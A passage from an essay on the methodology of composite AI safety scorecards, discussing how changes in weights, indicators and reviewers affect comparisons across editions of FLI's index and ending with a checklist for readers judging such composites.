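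Meta's score rose by 0.10, from 0.88 in December to 0.98 in July, but 0.08 of that gain comes from the change of weights. With the new weights in both editions, Meta barely improved, because its better grades in other domains only just made up for the fall in Current Harms. Each letter grade covers a range of scores, so the change could be anything from −0.02 to +0.12 (own calculation), though FLI could give the exact figure.

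New indicators are harder to handle because assessors may not have collected the evidence for them in earlier years, but assessors can at least report a second result that uses only the old indicators. A change of reviewers needs a separate check. Six people served on both of FLI's last two panels, so FLI could average only their grades in each edition and publish the difference, as long as every domain had enough graders that readers couldn't identify them.

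The OECD warns readers that different versions of the Better Life Index are not comparable, but gives them no way to follow a trend. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of AI models, shows two versions of Artificial Analysis' capability index for the same model. Readers can sort by either version and still see both. Only 15 of the 110 entries have a total under the newer version, and the gallery puts entries without a score last. A safety scorecard that puts companies without a score last should clearly label them as unscored, or readers will assume they are the worst.

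### A checklist for readers

A reader can judge a published composite by asking:

- Are the weights public at every level, and do the assessors give a reason for them that a critic could dispute?
- Which rule combines the domains, and can a high score in one hide a failure in another?
- Are the domain scores available as numbers precise enough to recompute the total? Letters are often too coarse for companies with close scores.
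- For companies next to each other in the ranking, at what weight would they swap places, and would anyone seriously defend that weight?
- Does each score come with its evidence and reasoning, and do the assessors disclose any ties to the companies?
- Which edition is it, when did the assessors stop collecting evidence, and what have they changed since the last one? If they changed the method, they should also publish the old results under the new method.
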